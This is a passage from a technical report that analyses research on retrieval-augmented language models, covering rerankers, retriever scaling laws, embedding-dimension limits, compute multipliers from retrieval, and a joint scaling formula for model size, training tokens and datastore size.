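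For comparison, they built an oracle, a reranker that is given the correct answer. It puts passages containing the answer first and ranks the rest by how many of the answer's words they contain. The oracle did considerably better than the cross-encoder, so useful passages were often among the 500 but not in the final three. The oracle is an optimistic benchmark, though, because a passage can contain the right name or date by chance and still steer the generator towards the answer.

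The oracle for CompactDS instead picks the three passages, out of 100, that most increase the generator's probability of giving the correct answer. The scores below are averages over MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best result with CompactDS | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, oracle with CompactDS | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no retrieval | 70.1 |

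With perfect selection, the small model would slightly outperform one almost nine times its size, without any additional text. But this oracle also benefits from luck. On a multiple-choice test, some of the 100 passages may push the generator towards the right letter by chance, and the oracle will select them.

Practical rerankers recover only a small part of the difference. When Lyu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rate the helpfulness of each passage from 1 to 10, average accuracy across the five tests rose from 55.1% to 56.0%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on MMLU Pro but fell by 2.9 on MATH. Lyu and colleagues suspect that judging whether a passage helps with a mathematics problem requires some reasoning first, which their reranker did not do.

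### A retriever trained on harder questions

Most retrievers learn from short factual questions whose answers appear in a passage. The questions in Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, average about 20 tokens. A difficult exam question can be much longer, and the most useful passage may explain a method or solve a similar problem in different words.

Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter retriever for such questions. They selected documents with educational value and had Llama 3.1 70B write a difficult question that each document would help answer. The model separately wrote a passage for each question that looks relevant but doesn't help answer it. They added about 100,000 of these examples, and 245,000 with questions of varied length, to 1.4 million ordinary ones.

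BRIGHT is a retrieval benchmark whose questions average 194 tokens and require reasoning to match with the right documents. ReasonIR-8B scored 24.4 out of 100 for the quality of its top ten results, compared with 20.9 for GritLM-7B, 14.8 for keyword search and 11.1 for Contriever. A version trained on the same mixture, but with easy questions in place of the hard ones, scored 22.3.

The next table shows how the choice of retriever affected answers when retrievers searched a filtered version of MassiveDS. The generators were Llama 3.1 8B for MMLU and Qwen2.5-7B for GPQA.

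| Retriever | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 31.3 |
| Contriever | 72.0 | 36.4 |
| GritLM-7B | 74.1 | 32.3 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 75.0 | 38.4 |

On MMLU, replacing Contriever with ReasonIR-8B raised retrieval's gain from 0.9 to 3.9 points, while expanding MassiveDS from a tenth of its size to its full size appeared to add only 0.1 points for Llama-2 7B. The generators differ, but these results suggest that a better retriever can help more than a much larger datastore. The GPQA results are less certain because the test set may be small. The percentages fit the 198-question Diamond subset, and if that subset was used, the entire gain from ReasonIR-8B is 14 questions.

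A larger retriever isn't always necessary. Shao and colleagues compared three small retrievers on a tenth of MassiveDS. The retrievers' scores differed by only 0.6 points on MMLU, but ranged from 30.8% to 34.0% on Natural Questions.

### Scaling laws for retrievers

Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to retrievers. *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval* (2024) found that a retriever's loss falls predictably as its parameters and the number of labelled training pairs increase. *ScalingNote* (2024) found the same for retrievers built from language models on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. At first, adding data helped more than enlarging the model, but once there was enough data, enlarging the model helped more.

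Labelled pairs are scarce, so developers usually train on the same ones many times. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, trained 35 retrievers on between 5,000 and 320,000 distinct pairs and recorded the lowest loss each one reached. The best fit was

L = 100.28 · M^(−0.16) · U^(−0.21)

where M is the number of the retriever's parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary, and U is the number of distinct pairs. Doubling M cuts the loss by about 10%, and doubling U cuts it by about 14%. But more pairs also require more training steps, so for the same compute, enlarging the retriever was about 1.46 times as effective.

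This formula multiplies the two terms, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues add them. A shortage of data therefore doesn't limit how far the loss can fall as the model grows. The fitted minimum loss is zero, which is unlikely to hold far beyond these small models, the largest of which was BERT-Base.

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, varied the length of the vectors instead. For a given model, the loss followed L = A·d^(−α) + δ, where d is the dimension and δ is the loss that remains at any dimension. For a 41-million-parameter BERT model tested on MS MARCO, δ was 0.024, while A·d^(−α) fell from 0.124 at 32 dimensions to 0.003 at 256. Longer vectors couldn't make up for a small model. On another test, a BERT model with eight layers and 256 dimensions beat one with four layers and 8,192 dimensions. On legal questions and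 searches for scientific papers, which differed from the training data, the curves were erratic, and some models got worse as their vectors grew.

None of these laws includes the size of the datastore. Fu and Zhan measured loss on a fixed set of 100,000 passages, while CompactDS has 1.85 billion. Killingback and colleagues scored the right passage against 256 others chosen at random, few of which would be easy to mistake for it. A vector that is long enough for this test may be too short for a search through billions of passages. The MassiveDS curves vary the size of the datastore but not the retriever. They all use Contriever, because a different retriever would have meant embedding the entire datastore again.

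### How many combinations a vector can represent

Some limits do not depend on training at all. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a retriever needs if, for every possible set of k passages out of n, some question must return exactly that set. They required each passage in the set to outscore all the others by at least 2γ. For vectors of length one, they proved that

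d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own question vector, and the margin forces these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. A space with d dimensions has room for only a limited number of them.

With γ = 0.1 and a billion passages, the minimum is 17 dimensions for sets of two, 81 for sets of ten and 6,177 for sets of 1,000. Making the datastore ten times larger adds only about one dimension for each passage in the set. Contriever has 768 dimensions, so for a system that retrieves ten passages, the proof does not rule out a datastore of any realistic size.

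In practice, making every pair of passages retrievable takes more dimensions than the proven minimum. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any text or encoder, until every pair was retrievable. With 100 passages, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the proven minimum is 4. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that 768 dimensions are enough for all pairs among 1.7 million passages, and 4,096 for 250 million. CompactDS holds far more passages than either figure, so its index almost certainly contains pairs that no question could return together. Most of these pairs would never matter, because few questions need two specific, unrelated passages. The limit is more relevant to questions that combine several conditions, such as a request for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand.

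Actual retrievers fail well before they reach this limit. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct results. The best vector retrievers struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into the top 100. They still couldn't solve the task when the collection held only the 46 descriptions that were correct for some question. Since 12 dimensions are enough to represent all the pairs in this small version, the dimension alone can't explain the failure. Training on similar examples barely helped.

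Other methods did much better. Keyword search was nearly perfect on the full test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 descriptions at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. But keyword search depends on exact wording, and its score fell by 89% when items in the small version were replaced with synonyms, compared with 39% for one of the vector retrievers. Combining keyword and vector search can offset their weaknesses. On BRIGHT, with questions that GPT-4 had rewritten in more detail, adding keyword scores to those of ReasonIR-8B raised its result from 29.9 to 32.0. Reranking ReasonIR-8B's top 100 passages with a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 36.9.

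## Retrieving from the model's own training data

Retrieval helps a generator even when the datastore holds its own training text and so contains no facts that are new to it. Fang and colleagues trained five models and let each one retrieve from the collections its training text came from. Retrieval removed about 23% of every model's errors on MMLU. They estimate that matching this improvement through training alone would take roughly three to seven times as much compute. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect in smaller models, where retrieving from training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving text held out of training.

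### Why text the model has already seen can help

Training on a passage changes a model's weights slightly but does not store a copy of the text. The model may therefore fail to learn a fact, or learn it in a form that it does not recall when answering a later question.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, measured how much a model learns from new documents. They added 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports to the training of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model. The documents were published too late to be in its original training data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents rose from 34.3% to only 37.2%. When they used the same number of tokens for blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages explaining the same material, accuracy rose to 42.3%. The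 original text therefore contained facts that the model could have learned but didn't.

Other facts are stored in the weights but hard for the model to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Smaller models had more trouble with storage, with Gemma 3 failing to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

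The direction of a question also matters. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but may be unable to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" It can easily answer both questions if the sentence is in the prompt. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that training stores information in a way that suits the task being learned at the time, and that retrieval makes the original text available for other tasks. Their experiments used an oracle that always found the relevant training example, so the results show what retrieval can do when the search succeeds.

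### Five models and one corpus

Fang and colleagues used the same corpus of about 1.2 trillion tokens for training and retrieval. Filtered web pages make up 80% of it, and the rest is Wikipedia, scientific papers, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and mathematics. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. At test time, an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters used exact search to find the 100 documents closest to the question, and a reranker of the same size ranked them.

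The smaller models were not trained on the whole corpus. The 6.4-billion-parameter model was trained on 147 billion tokens, at most an eighth of the total, so some of the text it retrieved was not in its training data. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a datastore containing only the text this model was trained on. Its MMLU accuracy was 48.7% without retrieval, 58.6% with this smaller datastore and 60.6% with the full corpus, so retrieving from its own training data gave 83% of the gain. The largest model was trained on at least 80% of every source, so almost everything it retrieved was already in its training data.

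### From accuracy to a compute multiplier

A compute multiplier expresses the benefit of retrieval as an amount of training. Fang and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

1. They measured the MMLU accuracy of all five models without retrieval and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from training compute.
2. They measured each model's accuracy with retrieval and used the curve to find how much compute a model without retrieval would need to match it.
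3. They divided this amount by the compute the model had actually used.

The curve is a bounded sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a fixed minimum and maximum:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + e^(−0.7968·z)), where z = log₁₀(C / 2.48×10²²)

The minimum, 0.25, is the score from random guessing. The maximum, 0.9407, is an estimate of the best achievable score, which is below 1 because some MMLU questions have faulty answers. At C = 2.48×10²² operations, accuracy is halfway between the two.

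The smallest model scored 0.6063 with retrieval. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.6907 gives 0.516, so this score lies 51.6% of the way up the curve. Solving for z gives 0.080, so C is 2.48×10²² × 10^0.080 = 2.98×10²². Dividing C by the 5.64×10²¹ operations the model used gives a multiplier of 5.28.

| Parameters | Training compute | MMLU, no retrieval | MMLU, with retrieval | Compute to match | Multiplier |
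|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 5.64×10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 2.98×10²² | 5.28 |
| 12.6B | 1.90×10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 1.36×10²³ | 7.17 |
| 23.3B | 7.04×10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 3.34×10²³ | 4.74 |
| 36.8B | 1.74×10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 7.35×10²³ | 4.23 |
| 77.8B | 7.34×10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.11×10²⁴ | 2.88 |

The multiplier averages 4.86, which Fang and colleagues round to five. They conclude that retrieval's advantage rises at first, which suggests that retrieval benefits from a better model, and then shrinks as scale increases.

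These multipliers depend heavily on the fitted curve. The last one requires extrapolation, because 2.11×10²⁴ operations is almost three times the compute of the largest training run. Without retrieval, the smallest and largest models scored 2.1 and 1.4 points below the curve, which makes their multipliers too low. The 12.6-billion-parameter model scored 2.3 points above it, which makes its multiplier too high. One way to correct for this is to use the curve to convert both of a model's accuracies, with and without retrieval, into training compute. The multipliers then become 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. They still fall overall, but the initial rise and the final drop disappear.

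Retrieving text the model was not trained on also raises the multiplier for the smaller models. The smallest model's published multiplier of 5.28 falls to about 3.8 if it retrieves only text it was trained on.

### The same results in points and in errors

The next table expresses the same five pairs of accuracies in two other ways. Fang and colleagues do not report these figures, which were calculated for this report from their published scores.

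| Parameters | Gain in percentage points | Errors without retrieval | Share of errors removed | Published multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 11.9 | 51.3% | 23.2% | 5.28 |
| 12.6B | 9.2 | 39.8% | 23.2% | 7.17 |
| 23.3B | 7.9 | 33.8% | 23.3% | 4.74 |
| 36.8B | 6.7 | 28.9% | 23.1% | 4.23 |
| 77.8B | 5.5 | 23.7% | 23.4% | 2.88 |

As training compute grew 130-fold, the gain from retrieval, in points, fell by more than half, only because the larger models had fewer errors left to correct. The share of errors that retrieval removed hardly changed.

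The multiplier can fall even though this share is constant, because it also depends on how much extra training reduces errors. On the fitted curve, doubling the compute removes about 8% of the errors at the smallest budget and 13% at the largest. Removing 23% of the errors therefore takes about three doublings (8 times the compute) at the smallest budget, but only about two (4 times) at the largest.

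It is less certain whether each doubling of compute removes a larger share of errors than the last. A power law, in which each doubling removes 10% of the errors, comes within 1.5 points of all five scores without retrieval, while the sigmoid misses by up to 2.3. Under the power law, retrieval improves scores as much as using about 5.4 times the compute, at every scale. The power law can't hold indefinitely, because faulty questions keep the error rate above zero, but five models are too few to show which curve is right within this range. The finding that retrieval removes a constant share of errors is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the choice of curve.

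### Differences between subjects

Fang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each of MMLU's four groups of subjects. The last two columns are again calculated from their scores.

| Subjects | Multiplier, smallest model | Multiplier, largest model | Errors removed, smallest model | Errors removed, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 6.82 | 3.52 | 22% | 22% |
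| Humanities | 2.69 | 1.55 | 16% | 14% |
| Social sciences | 3.42 | 2.22 | 25% | 28% |
| Other, including medicine | 9.80 | 6.48 | 31% | 30% |

The researchers were surprised by the high multiplier for science and mathematics, because they had expected retrieval to help most where questions test recall. The multiplier was high partly because extra training helped less in these subjects. Without retrieval, going from the smallest model to the largest removed about half of the errors in science and mathematics, compared with almost two-thirds in the social sciences. Retrieval removed a larger share of errors in the social sciences, but the multiplier was lower there because extra training also helped more. The humanities come last on either measure.

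Individual subjects show no clear pattern. The smallest model gained 21.1 points on medical genetics, 18.5 on world religions, 17.9 on philosophy and 16.9 on high school physics. The physics gain was only 5.7 points when the datastore was a random sample the size of the model's training text. These figures are noisy because each subject has few questions.

Retrieval and a larger model corrected answers to similar kinds of questions. On MMLU, moving from 6.4 to 12.6 billion parameters changed 39.7% of the answers, while adding retrieval to the smaller model changed 28.1%. The two changes raised accuracy by almost the same amount, 11.5 and 11.9 points, so retrieval changed fewer answers for a similar gain. Fang and colleagues infer that where retrieval fails, the model is more often ignoring the documents than being misled by them. But two separately trained models will differ on many questions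 by chance.

### SimpleQA depends on Wikipedia

SimpleQA depends much more on one source, Wikipedia, which contains the answers to more than 70% of its short factual questions. The two smallest models had trained on only part of Wikipedia, and the 6.4-billion-parameter model had seen about a third of it. When retrieval was limited to an amount of text similar to what each model had seen, scores jumped between these two models and the three larger ones, which had seen all of Wikipedia at least once. That jump reflects what was in the datastore, so it is weak evidence of how retrieval scales with generator size.

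Even the way developers extract text from Wikipedia pages makes a large difference. Fang and colleagues tested several versions of the text with Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data is not public but probably overlaps with their data.

| Datastore | SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Standard Wikipedia extraction, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Another standard extraction, June 2025 | 59.1% |
| Their own extraction, June 2025 | 69.0% |
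| Their own extraction and all other sources | 73.7% |
| Their own extraction and the pages cited by SimpleQA | 85.2% |

The standard extractions often lose lists, tables and the information boxes beside articles, where many dates and names appear. Recovering them added about 10 points between the two versions from June 2025. More than a trillion tokens from the other sources added only another 4.7 points, whereas the non-Wikipedia web pages cited as evidence in SimpleQA, few of which were in Common Crawl, added 16.2.

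Text that is better for training isn't necessarily better for retrieval. 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens scored 53.4% on MMLU when the text came from DCLM and 42.9% when it came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When Llama 3.1 8B used the two as datastores, with a reranker, its scores were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.6%.

### Reranking and repeated sampling

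Fang and colleagues then tested how much more Llama 3.1 8B could gain from the same datastore by using more computation per question. In every run, the model reasoned step by step before answering. In self-consistency, or majority voting, the model answers each question several times and the system keeps the most common answer. In the last row, the model also receives more varied documents and a different random selection of them in each attempt, so that one misleading document is less likely to decide the vote.

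| Method | SimpleQA | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 1.5 | 71.6 | 48.7 | 30.6 |
| Voting only | – | 75.3 | 55.9 | 31.4 |
| Retrieval | 65.7 | 76.6 | 56.7 | 33.2 |
| Retrieval and reranker | 74.0 | 77.7 | 56.8 | 34.8 |
| Retrieval, reranker and voting | – | 81.0 | 64.3 | 36.1 |
| All of these, with varied documents | – | 82.1 | 64.4 | 36.8 |

Reranking helped most on SimpleQA, where one document is often enough to answer the question, and made almost no difference on MATH-500. Voting does not help on SimpleQA because it can't supply a missing fact.

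On the other tests, retrieval and voting fixed largely different errors. On MMLU, voting alone added 3.7 points and retrieval with reranking added 6.1. Together they added 9.4, close to the sum of 9.8. The combined gain would have been much smaller if both had fixed the same errors.

Retrieval with reranking removed 21% of Llama's errors on MMLU, close to the 23% for the five models trained from scratch, even though Llama had trained on far more tokens per parameter. Fang and colleagues estimated Llama's compute multiplier at 3.56 for retrieval with reranking and 11.1 for all the methods combined. These multipliers rely on the curve fitted to their own models and count only training compute, not the compute used to read documents and answer each question many times.

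### Missing information or extra processing?

Fang and colleagues conclude that current pretraining methods leave much of the information in their datasets unused. The gains in science and mathematics also lead them to suggest that a longer prompt may help by giving the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains.

Extra computation alone can help some models answer factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning switched off. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. The benefit stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

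However, Gemini 2.5 Flash had learned to reason at length before answering, whereas the five models trained by Fang and colleagues had only ordinary pretraining. Meaningless text has little effect on models that answer directly. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found that giving a model the prompt twice significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it, while padding the prompt with full stops to the same length had no benefit. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), neutral filler text lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 59.1% to 57.5%.

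Real documents on the wrong subject can do more harm. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, gave six models with 2.4 to 9 billion parameters questions about medical and financial conference talks. The average score was 0.231 with no documents, 0.748 with documents from the right field and 0.100 with documents from the other field.

The SimpleQA results also count against the extra-processing explanation. Llama read similar amounts of text from each version of Wikipedia, but its score was 13.6 points higher with the best extraction than with the worst, so the content of the documents must have made the difference.

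On MMLU, the documents may help less directly, by helping the model recall something in its weights without stating the answer. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. In one case, a list of the first nine kings of Nepal helped it name the tenth. A passage about a physics law might work the same way on an exam question. Researchers could test this by removing the answers from the retrieved documents and measuring how much of the gain remains, but Fang and colleagues did not do so.

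If retrieved documents mostly help the model recall facts it learned in training, it has learned more than its scores suggest. They may instead mostly supply facts it failed to learn. In both cases, the training data contains information that the model can use but can't produce when asked, which supports the conclusion of Fang and colleagues.

Better training may not be able to put all of this information into the same number of parameters, because a 6.4-billion-parameter model may not have room for every fact in 147 billion tokens. The retrieval system also adds knowledge from other data, which was used to train its existing encoder and reranker, and the multiplier leaves out the compute for that training. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, explanations in several formats taught the same model more facts for the same number of tokens, which is more direct evidence that training itself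 can improve. That advantage was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size up to 32 billion, the largest size they tested.

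## One formula for model size, training tokens and datastore size

Shao and colleagues varied model size, training length and datastore size together, but used checkpoints from other developers' models. Singh and colleagues trained their own generators and fitted one formula, L(N, D, R), to the results. The formula predicts that smaller and less-trained models gain more from a datastore. But when they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead of perplexity, they found that larger and longer-trained models gained more.

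### The experiment

The generators follow the design of OLMo-2 and come in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. All of them were trained on up to 100 billion tokens from the web collection DCLM. The datastores also come from DCLM, so the training text and stored text are the same kind of text but differ in quantity. In the main experiment, the stored text is held out, meaning the generator never trained on it.

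The datastores hold up to 20 tokens per model parameter but no more than about 20 billion tokens in total, so a model with 3 billion parameters has fewer than seven datastore tokens per parameter. All the experiments use the same retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has more parameters than any of the generators.

Singh and colleagues fitted the formula separately to each of nine tests. Four contain science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ), three require everyday knowledge or reasoning (HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA), and the other two are Natural Questions and SimpleQA.

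### The formula, term by term

The formula subtracts a gain from retrieval from a baseline without retrieval:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η·R/10⁹)

The baseline P(N, D) has the same form as the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with N and D in billions:

P(N, D) = A·(N/10⁹)^(−α) + B·(D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

On Natural Questions, α is 0.36 and β is 0.35, so increasing either parameters or training tokens tenfold removes about 56% of the corresponding penalty.

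The retrieval term has four parts:

- C sets the overall size of the gain. For a model with 1 billion parameters and ten training tokens per parameter, the next two factors equal 1, and the gain is C·log(1 + η·R/10⁹).
- (N/10⁹)^(−δ) makes the gain depend on model size. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more. If it is negative, larger models do.
- ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) does the same for training. If ζ is positive, the gain shrinks as the model trains on more tokens per parameter.
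- log(1 + η·R/10⁹) describes growth with the datastore. It is zero without a datastore. Once η·R/10⁹ is far above 1, every doubling of R adds the same amount.

Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests. The next table illustrates their effect using invented values of C = 0.01, δ = 0.3 and ζ = 0.2. With η at 10⁶ and a datastore of a billion tokens, the logarithm is 13.8.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Size factor | Training factor | Reduction in L |
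|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 million | 10 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 136 million | 100 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With these constants, the small model gains two and a half times as much from the same datastore as the large one, and extra training reduces that gain by more than a third.

L is gold-answer perplexity averaged over characters, not loss, although the formula looks like the one for loss. The fitted floor for StrategyQA confirms this. Its L₀ is 7.67, which is possible for a perplexity, but as a loss per character it would be worse than guessing at random among all 256 possible bytes, which gives 5.5. The floor for SciQ is 0.95, below the perplexity of 1 that a perfect model would have. The floors are therefore constants that help the curve fit within the tested range, not estimates of what an ideal model could achieve.

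### How well it predicts

Singh and colleagues tested the formula with cross-validation. They divided the trained models into five groups, fitted the formula to four and predicted the results of the fifth, then repeated this for each group. They kept each model's results at all datastore sizes in the same group. Otherwise the formula could have predicted a model's perplexity with 2 billion stored tokens from the same model's perplexity with 1 billion, which is much easier.

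The average error was 6.29%. With all models of one size left out instead, it rose to 10.96%, mainly because the formula predicted the 30-million-parameter models poorly. Users of a scaling law usually want to extrapolate to larger models, but this test provides little evidence of how well the formula does that, because the largest size is only about three times the next one.

Much of the error probably comes from the baseline. The formula for P(N, D), which predicts performance without retrieval, missed by an average of 7.7% on held-out models and 13.6% on held-out sizes. Some baseline fits also look unreliable. For StrategyQA, α is exactly 2.0000, which suggests that the fitting procedure reached a limit. Results on this test also varied more between training runs with different random seeds than results on most other tests.

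The main alternative is an additive law, in which a datastore of a given size lowers perplexity by the same amount for every model. Letting the gain depend on N and D/N reduced the error on held-out model sizes by about 16%, so the additive law's error must have been about 13%. This supports letting the gain vary between models, but the improvement is only about two percentage points. For a single model and test, the prediction error can easily exceed the datastore's effect. At a perplexity of 2, an error of 6.29% is 0.13, which is larger than the 3-billion-parameter model's gain in the invented example.

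### Likelihood and accuracy give opposite answers

Gold-answer perplexity ignores the wrong answers, so Singh and colleagues also fitted the formula to two other measures on the six multiple-choice tests.

One is the error rate. The other is the Brier loss, which first rescales the probabilities of the options so that they add up to 1. If q_j is the rescaled probability of option j, the Brier loss is

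Σ (q_j − y_j)², summed over the options

where y_j is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Like perplexity, it changes smoothly, but like the error rate, it takes the wrong answers into account.

In this invented example, a question has four options. For the small model, the retrieved passages are on the right subject and make every option three times as likely. For the large model, they move a little probability from the most likely wrong answer to the correct one.

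| Model | Probability of correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Fall in loss on the correct answer | Brier loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no retrieval | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | 0.88 | wrong |
| Small, with retrieval | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.88 | wrong |
| Large, no retrieval | 0.20 | 0.25 | – | 0.62 | wrong |
| Large, with retrieval | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | right |

For the small model, the other two options each have a probability of 0.01, rising to 0.03. For the large model, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02. The small model has the larger gain in likelihood, but only the large model's result improves.

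In the experiments too, smaller, less-trained models gained more in the likelihood of the correct answer, while larger, more-trained models gained more in Brier loss and accuracy. δ and ζ both had the same signs in the fits for Brier loss and error rate on five of the six tests, but in the fits for perplexity and error rate on only one. The reversal appears once the calculation includes the wrong answers. It isn't just a side effect of counting answers as right or wrong, because Brier loss is smooth and shows it too.

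Some disagreements of this kind arise only from the scale used to measure performance. Emadi shows that rescaling a score can reverse an interaction without changing which system is better. If a score is b₁·b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the amounts of two resources, more of one makes the other more useful. The score −1/(b₁·b₂) ranks every system in the same order but reverses this effect. Perplexity and its logarithm, loss, can differ in this way. Suppose retrieval lowers a small model's perplexity from 4.0 to 3.4 and a large model's from 2.0 to 1.6. The small model's perplexity falls more (0.6 against 0.4), but the large model's loss falls more (0.22 against 0.16). The finding that smaller models gain more in likelihood may therefore depend partly on fitting the formula to perplexity.

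Accuracy is different because it depends on which of several answers the model chooses, and rescaling the likelihood of one answer can't determine that choice. Emadi points out that a larger model can need less factual help and still use the evidence better when choosing an answer. Very small models, like the Pythia models on MMLU, may also perform too close to random guessing for any passage to help them choose.

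The accuracy gain from retrieval does not keep growing with model size. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, the gain on MMLU shrank from 11.9 points at 6.4 billion parameters to 5.5 at 77.8 billion. This is compatible with the earlier result if the gain in points first rises and then falls. Their curve for accuracy without retrieval shows how this could happen. If retrieval always had the same effect as five times the training compute, then on that curve it would add about 5 points for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations, almost 10 at 10²², and between 5 and 6 at 10²⁴. The gain is smaller for the weakest models because they are on the flat lower part of the curve, and for the strongest because they have few errors left.

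The largest training run of Singh and colleagues took about 1.8×10²¹ operations (6 times 3 billion parameters times 100 billion tokens), less than a third of the smallest run of Fang and colleagues. Singh and colleagues would then have measured the rising part of the curve, and Fang and colleagues the falling part. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the two studies, because their tests differ and the curve has no data below 5.6×10²¹ operations. Still, the possibility is a reason not to expect frontier models, which are far larger than any of these, to gain more points from retrieval just because 3-billion-parameter models gained more than smaller ones.

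### How many training tokens a stored token replaces

One way around the problem of scale is to ask what it would cost to reach the same performance by other means. Singh and colleagues do this with an exchange rate, σ, the number of additional training tokens that one stored token replaces. They take a model's perplexity with retrieval, L*, and use the baseline formula to find how many training tokens, D_eff, a model of the same size would need to reach it without retrieval:

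D_eff = ((L* − L₀ − A·N^(−α)) / B)^(−1/β)

σ = (D_eff − D) / R

If a model trained on 10 billion tokens performs as well with a billion stored tokens as it would after training on 13 billion, σ is 3.

Across the tests, σ passes 1 at about five training tokens per parameter, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 6.4. Training on a token is worth more than storing it in the datastore below that ratio, and less above it. Developers usually train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, so most models in practical use are well past the threshold, if it holds for models of their size.

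The average hides large differences between tests:

| Test | σ at D/N = 1 | σ at D/N = 10 | σ at D/N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.38 | 27.83 | 64.40 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.06 | 9.14 | 11.20 |
| SciQ | 0.20 | 11.69 | 78.62 |
| Natural Questions | 0.23 | 2.72 | 13.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.32 | 6.05 | −10.49 |
| StrategyQA | 7.89 | 0.95 | 105.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | 677.93 | 1216.95 | 1951.00 |

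In this table, σ rises with training mostly because further training becomes less useful, not because retrieval becomes more useful. With β = 0.35, as on Natural Questions, a model that has trained on ten times as much text needs about 22 times as many additional tokens for the same small improvement. If retrieval always lowered perplexity by the same small amount, σ would rise 22-fold with every tenfold increase in training. On Natural Questions it rose only about 12-fold and then fivefold.

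The benefit is easier to judge as a percentage of the training text. At the Natural Questions rates, for a model with 1 billion parameters, a datastore of 1 billion tokens is worth 23% more training text when the model is trained on one token per parameter. The figure is 27% at ten tokens per parameter and 14% at 100, even though σ rises 59-fold between one and 100.

The same effect is extreme on CommonsenseQA, where β is only 0.087. Cutting the data penalty by 10% there takes 3.4 times as much training text, compared with 1.35 times on Natural Questions, so almost any improvement from retrieval looks equivalent to a very large amount of extra training text. The negative value for OpenBookQA means the model with retrieval did worse than the baseline formula predicts without retrieval.

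The exchange rate of σ = 10 is also an average over the whole datastore. Singh and colleagues found that a datastore with one token per parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain. If the other 9% arrives by 20 tokens per parameter, a token in the first portion contributes on average about 190 times as much as a later one. Because the rate isn't fixed, a datastore 20 times as large will replace less than 20 times as much training.

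The same problem affects another of the paper's measures, the reduction in perplexity per billion stored tokens. In the paper's first version, this figure was much higher for the smallest models. But if every model has one stored token per parameter, a 30-million-parameter model has a datastore one-hundredth the size of a 3-billion-parameter model's, so the same reduction in perplexity is 100 times as large per stored token.

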